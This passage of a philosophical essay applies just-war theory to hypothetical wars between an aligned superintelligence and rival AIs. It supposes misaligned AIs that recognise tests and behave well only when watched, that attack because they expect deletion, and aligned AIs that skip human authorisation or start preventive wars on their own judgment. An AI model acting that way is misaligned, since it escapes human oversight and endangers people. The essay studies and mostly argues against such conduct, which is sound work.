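An aligned superintelligence by definition reliably acts on good values, so it would not carry out a threat to burn galaxies. A rival that could study its code would know the threat was empty. The aligned AI could make the threat credible by rewriting its own values, or by building a separate machine that would burn the galaxies automatically. Either would be extremely dangerous, because a false alarm could then ruin half the reachable universe.

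Kenny holds that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it. Some Catholic leaders thought a country could keep nuclear weapons while resolving never to use them. Kenny grants that this is consistent, but points out that the weapons might no longer deter an enemy who knew about the resolution. The US bishops accepted deterrence only as a step towards disarmament, and did not allow anyone to intend a disproportionate attack.

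*Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass, 2020) suggests that acquiring nuclear weapons might be least bad for a state that faces a radical enemy, has no reasonable alternative left, does not use the weapons for blackmail, and works actively to get rid of them. An aligned AI could meet a similar standard if it built weapons for burning galaxies only to protect people from extermination, but not if it used them to bargain for a bigger share of space.

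### Supreme emergency

Walzer permits deliberately killing civilians only in what he calls a supreme emergency. This exception concerns how to fight, not whether to go to war, but it is a useful guide to how bad an outcome has to be before someone who takes rights seriously will accept violating them.

The threat must be both imminent and morally catastrophic, as Primoratz (2011) explains in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*. Walzer thinks Britain met both conditions early in the Second World War, when it feared defeat by Nazi Germany and seemed to have no other effective way to fight. He defends the first stage of its bombing of German cities on those grounds, but not most of the bombing, which came after it was clear that Germany would not win.

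Other philosophers think the exception is too dangerous. Stephen Nathanson points out that people in serious danger nearly always feel that they face a supreme emergency, as many Americans did after the attacks of September 11. C. A. J. Coady, who would rather have no exception, objects that Walzer offers it to states but denies it to other groups. Brian Orend thinks that killing civilians is wrong even in a supreme emergency, but that we might excuse leaders who act out of desperate fear for their survival. Primoratz replies that the people who planned the bombing of Germany discussed it in committees and were not in a blind panic. That excuse would apply even less to a superintelligence.

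Primoratz allows a narrower exception for what he calls a moral disaster, which is the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its homeland. He excludes the loss of political independence and enslavement. He leaves out enslavement because people would prefer it to extermination and because slaves can always hope to be free one day.

By this standard, an AI that was about to kill everyone or drive humanity from Earth would be causing a moral disaster. Taking three quarters of the universe would not qualify, because no people would be exterminated or driven from its home, though the loss might be just as permanent as an extermination. Enslavement by a superintelligence is a harder case, because if there was no hope of ever being free, one of Primoratz's two reasons for not counting enslavement as a moral disaster would no longer apply.

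Both sides might claim the exception, and *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether an enemy should be able to. A misaligned AI that was losing a war could say that it faced extermination. If it had moral standing, this claim would be hard to dismiss unless it had brought the danger on itself by attacking. Promising to spare a defeated rival would therefore be prudent as well as humane, since a rival that expected to survive would have less reason to destroy everything as it lost.

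### When the stakes are astronomical

On Bostrom's figures, delaying space settlement by one second loses far more possible lives than there are people alive today. Someone who gave possible lives the same weight as actual ones would therefore have to let everyone on Earth die if that made expansion start a second sooner. An AI that followed this reasoning might be aligned with a theory of value that some people hold, but it would be as dangerous to people alive today as any misaligned AI.

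The same arithmetic could justify almost any harm in a war over galaxies. A war that destroyed a fifth of everything would still yield 4.6 billion more galaxies on average than the 25 per cent settlement with a paperclip maximiser. The deaths of billions of people would count for very little against that gain.

One way to block this conclusion is to refuse to weigh the benefits against the harms. Bass quotes Kenny's view that when a policy involves genocide, murder, torture or enslavement, we should not even ask what good it will do. This rule protects people from being sacrificed for a larger benefit, but it would also forbid killing one innocent person to save a galaxy full of them. Many people who believe in rights would reject so strict a rule, because they think a catastrophe can override a right. If a large enough benefit could also override a right, billions of galaxies would surely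 be enough.

Kavka offers a better reply, although he was writing about nuclear weapons. He lets very large stakes override other moral rules only under three restrictions. The stakes must be harms to prevent, not benefits to gain. People must be likely to suffer serious injustices if the agent does not act. And the act must carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He adds the last restriction so that people who believe some acts are always wrong can accept his argument.

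The restrictions would exclude most wars over resources. Happy lives that might one day fill an empty galaxy are a potential benefit, and nobody is wronged if those lives never begin. Preventing humanity's extermination or stopping the torture of digital minds would qualify. This seems the right place to draw the line, but it depends on treating harms and lost benefits very differently. Someone who holds the total view will object that a wasted galaxy should count for much more, because the lives in it could have been wonderful.

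Another reply is that nobody should kill people for a tiny chance of a huge benefit. Suppose a war would kill 8 billion bystanders and had one chance in 100 billion of saving a galaxy with room for a billion trillion people. On average, it would save room for 10 billion people, which is more than it would kill, so judging by expected numbers would favour the war. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger talks a man into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. However unlikely the man thinks the promise is to be kept, the stranger can make up for it by promising a larger reward.

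Nobody can estimate a probability as small as one in 100 billion for the outcome of a war. So much killing might be just as likely to cause the loss of a galaxy as to prevent it, and the two chances would then cancel out. An aligned AI would estimate better than people, but it would have the same difficulty with events that have never happened.

Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would be simpler, but the cut-off would have to apply to the combined risk from everyone who acts in the same way. Otherwise, if many star systems each ran a tiny risk of setting off vacuum decay, each could ignore its own risk while the total grew large.

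A cut-off for very small probabilities also seems more reasonable for killing than for caution. Kenny argues that even an uncertain catastrophe can be a good reason to hold back. An AI that cancelled an experiment over a very small risk of vacuum decay might lose some knowledge, but one that killed billions of people for an equally small chance of saving a galaxy would almost certainly have killed them for nothing.

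Distrust of tiny probabilities gives no reason to reject a war with a high chance of success, and Kavka's restrictions do not rule out every war. Suppose a rival was tormenting trillions of minds, no settlement would stop it, and a war had a 60 per cent chance of doing so. Ruining most of the reachable galaxies in the fighting could be proportionate if hardly any of them were inhabited. But if winning required deliberately burning galaxies full of innocent people, the war would violate Kavka's third restriction, however many minds it freed.

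## Who could decide on such a war, and how sure must they be?

Before starting a war said to have a 60 per cent chance of freeing trillions of tormented minds, someone would have to establish that those minds existed and that the odds were right. They would also need the right to commit everyone else to the war. Just-war theorists call this right legitimate authority, but they have never agreed on a standard of proof for the factual claims.

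### Sovereigns and individuals

Aquinas made the authority of a sovereign his first condition for a just war. Braun (2018), in *Just war and the question of authority*, explains why. A private person can take a grievance to a higher court and has no authority to call up an army, whereas a ruler has no higher court to go to and is responsible for the common good. Medieval church lawyers also had the practical motive of reining in the many warlords and bandits who claimed a right to fight.

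Pope Innocent IV held that anyone may fight back on the spot to protect themselves or their property, and he called this defence rather than war. An aligned superintelligence could use the same permission to shoot down a weapon heading for Earth, but not to send a fleet against the weapon's owner a century later.

In *Cosmopolitan War*, Fabre rejects the requirement that a sovereign authorize a war. She argues that if a war is just because it protects individual rights, individuals and groups may wage it as well as states. Braun sides with Aquinas, fearing that the world would be much more violent if anyone had the right to go to war.

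Fabre's view is most persuasive when people have no government to protect them, or when their government is the attacker. Braun's worry becomes more serious as more AIs are able to act. Suppose ten aligned AIs each study a harmless neighbour, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to destroy it. If any one may attack alone, the chance of an unjust war is about 40 per cent. If six must agree, it falls to about three in a million. Both figures hold only if the AIs make mistakes independently, and AIs with the same training might all make the same one.

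### Consent, delegation or being right

An AI acting for humanity could claim that people had consented to the war, that they had delegated the decision, or simply that it was right.

Being right may be enough to justify stopping a massacre, but a war over humanity's share of the galaxies would need humanity's authorisation. In *Just War Theory*, Lazar mentions that a state can get its people's authorisation through an explicit vote or a standing licence in its constitution.

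A vote would be clearer, but a superintelligence might be able to persuade voters of almost anything. Their consent would mean little if the AI had supplied all their information. It also matters who gets a vote. Elara-3 tells the White House about its deal, but nobody asks the rest of humanity before giving away three quarters of the universe.

If the AI skipped the vote because it could predict the result, it would not have the voters' consent, even if its prediction were perfect. Similarly, a neighbour who would have lent you his car if you had asked has not given you permission to take it.

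Delegating the decision in advance suits emergencies better. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. People could give an aligned AI similar authority, listing the wrongs it may respond to with force and the weapons it may use.

They should also be able to withdraw the mandate, and how long they have to do so depends on how fast the weapon travels. A fleet travelling to Andromeda at half the speed of light would take 5 million years, and a recall order would catch it if people sent the order within the first 2.5 million. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would have only about 25,000 years to send the order, and they could not recall a laser beam at all, because no signal travels faster than light.

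### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People already disagree about how much authority to delegate to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that once the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

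Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports Amodei's view that efficiency and security are never good enough reasons to give up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its original story.

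A war would involve decisions on both sides of Amodei's line, from intercepting a missile, which is a task, to choosing to fight for galaxies, which is clearly a matter for government. But an AI given the task of keeping Earth safe might conclude that only a preventive war could accomplish it. Mills points out that Amodei has also said fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first.

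Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A limited AI would be easier to command, but it might lose a war against one without such limits.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without taking seriously the difficult questions behind them. One such question is how useful a human veto would be if the AI has ten minutes to respond to an attack, or if nobody can understand its evidence.

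Some people in the industry may accept a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience in October that many of his peers share a "silent consensus" that AI will take over from humans as the driving force in society. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said they consider this inevitable, but not necessarily good. Even if they are right, their forecast does not authorise an AI to start a war.

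### Would winning galaxies spoil a just war?

The criterion of right intention may be worth reviving for a war between superintelligences. Philosophers now pay it almost no attention, and Lazar thinks they have good reason. The criterion comes from an age when princes went to war and just-war theory was meant to guide their confessors. But a superintelligence that directed its whole side would be more like a prince than a modern government is.

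If an aligned AI fights to stop a massacre and ends up with a billion captured galaxies, the gain alone does not show that its intention was wrong. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer counts India's 1971 invasion of East Pakistan, which stopped mass killing by the Pakistani army, as a humanitarian intervention, even though India also wanted to weaken Pakistan. He does so partly because Indian troops left quickly and did not try to control the new state of Bangladesh. He is more critical of the United States in Cuba in 1898. American forces ended a brutal Spanish campaign there but then occupied the island, and the United States kept a right to intervene afterwards.

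These cases suggest asking whether the aligned AI would stop fighting as soon as the massacre stopped. Another test is whether it would have fought if its rival had held nothing worth taking. Inspectors could run this second test on an AI, though not on a prince, by giving a copy the same evidence of a massacre in a scenario where the rival held no galaxies and seeing whether it still chose war. The copy might realise that it was being tested.

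It would be simpler to remove the temptation by having the AI agree, before the war, to hand any captured galaxies to a neutral trustee. Francisco de Vitoria, the sixteenth-century theologian, allowed a just victor to recover the costs of a war from the enemy. A similar rule would let the aligned side keep enough to replace what it had lost.

### When both sides think they are right

Vitoria denied that a war could really be just on both sides, but he thought both sides could believe they were in the right without being at fault. His example in *On the American Indians* (1539) is the Spaniards in the Americas, who he believed had a right to travel and trade there. The inhabitants might attack these armed strangers out of understandable fear. The Spaniards could then defend themselves, but they could not plunder the inhabitants or seize their cities, though they would be allowed to do so against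 a guilty enemy.

A misaligned AI could be in the same position as the inhabitants. If it attacked because it had good reason to think that humans were about to delete it, the aligned side could defend itself but should not take galaxies from it as punishment. Other rivals would not have this excuse, such as a paperclip maximiser, which might know that humans considered its attack wrong and not care.

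Vitoria also told princes to listen to their opponents' arguments before going to war. In *On the Law of War* (1539), he considers two rulers with doubtful claims to a territory that nobody holds. He says that if one offers to divide it, the other must accept, even if he is strong enough to take it all. This case closely resembles a dispute over unreached galaxies. Under Vitoria's rule, an aligned AI that turned down a fair division would have no just cause for war over them, and neither would its rival.

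### How much proof?

In *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015), Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse if the killer had more reason to think the victim was innocent. Doubt therefore counts against an attack twice, because it means the victims are more likely to be innocent and it makes killing them a more serious wrong if they are.

On this view, how sure an attacker needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Lazar does not give a formula, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Suppose attacking a rival would save B lives if the threat is real. If it is not, the attack would kill H minds that have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack. Count each wrongful killing as k times as bad as failing to save a life. Attacking is then better than holding back only if the probability of a real threat is above kH / (B + kH).

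The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which suggests setting k at 10. The table shows how sure an aligned AI would have to be if 8 billion people were in danger.

| Innocent minds killed by mistake | If k is 1 | If k is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 91% |
| 800 billion | 99% | 99.9% |

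The 1.2 per cent threshold in the top row is alarmingly low. Almost any powerful AI might seem at least that likely to attempt a massacre, so this formula would let an aligned AI kill 10 million innocent minds on little more than a suspicion. A jury may not convict someone who is probably innocent, however terrible the crime. An aligned AI should likewise need good evidence that its rival has already done something wrong, even if the formula would allow war without it.

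An aligned AI could take less harmful steps on weaker evidence. In the United States, police may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, but they need probable cause to arrest them, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The AI might similarly move its defences closer on suspicion, blockade a rival once an attack seemed likely, and destroy inhabited computers only when it was almost certain.

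### Proof that the aligned side is aligned

An AI that wants to fight for humanity would also have to show that it was aligned, and present methods cannot confirm this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company would very likely have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. But it lists as a limitation that the models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

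In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a critique by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low would not apply to a superintelligence.

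Tests that an AI can recognise provide little evidence that it is aligned. Suppose people start out 90 per cent confident that their AI is aligned. If an aligned AI always passes a test and a misaligned one passes half the time, a pass raises their confidence to about 95 per cent. If a misaligned AI always recognises the test and behaves well, a pass should leave their confidence at 90 per cent.

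Suppose this AI reports that a rival is about to attack. If people have only its word, they can hardly be more confident in the report than they are in the AI. If that confidence is 90 per cent, it falls just short of the 91 per cent in the table for a war that might kill 8 billion innocent minds. They would do better to get evidence from sources the AI does not control, such as telescopes they can read themselves, or AIs that other people built and trained differently. The rival's account might help too, although the rival would have reasons to lie.

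### Would the rule permit a war on us?

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) considers how extraterrestrials might attack us for ethical reasons. Some might hold a universalist ethics, which values certain things wherever they occur and whoever has them. If they valued ecosystems, they might decide the galaxy would be better without humans. They could notice that greenhouse gases were changing Earth's atmosphere, infer that a destructive civilisation was growing quickly, and strike before it spread and became harder to stop.

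These extraterrestrials would see themselves as the aligned side in a preventive war. A rule that permits war on anyone with worse values would permit them to attack us if their values were better than ours, and they would act on it even if they only believed their values were better. If being right were enough to authorize a war, they would not need anyone's permission either.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, makes a related argument about a community of advanced civilisations that might already exist. He thinks such a community may have its own norms, and that a newcomer's morality would not settle how hard it may push for its goals. He compares this to sharing a train sleeping compartment with people who want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. The comparison works well when little is at stake, but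 it would be a poor reason to accept norms that allowed others to exterminate us.

Testing a rule for symmetry is useful even to someone who doesn't believe in Bostrom's community. Before adopting a rule about when to attack, an aligned AI could ask whether humans would accept the same rule if a stronger agent with very different values followed it. Humans would not accept such an agent following a rule that permits attacking anyone with worse values.

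A rule based on wrongs done works much better. "You may use force to stop a massacre" applies equally to humans, AIs and extraterrestrials, while still distinguishing killers from their victims. Vitoria similarly denied that rejecting Christianity or sinning against natural law gave Spain grounds for war against the peoples of the Americas, but he allowed force to save innocent people from human sacrifice. Such a rule would permit force against an AI that killed people for their atoms, but not against one that only filled empty galaxies with paperclips.

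The extraterrestrials might reply that humans do wrong too. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them raised in factory farms. If animals can be wronged, a rule that permits war only in response to wrongs does not give humanity complete immunity. It probably shouldn't, since protecting humans whatever they did would be favouritism. The requirement that war be a last resort would protect us better. Visitors who could cross interstellar space could surely warn us first, or show us how to make meat without animals. An aligned AI that found a rival mistreating digital minds would owe the rival a similar warning and offer of help, unless the victims could not wait.
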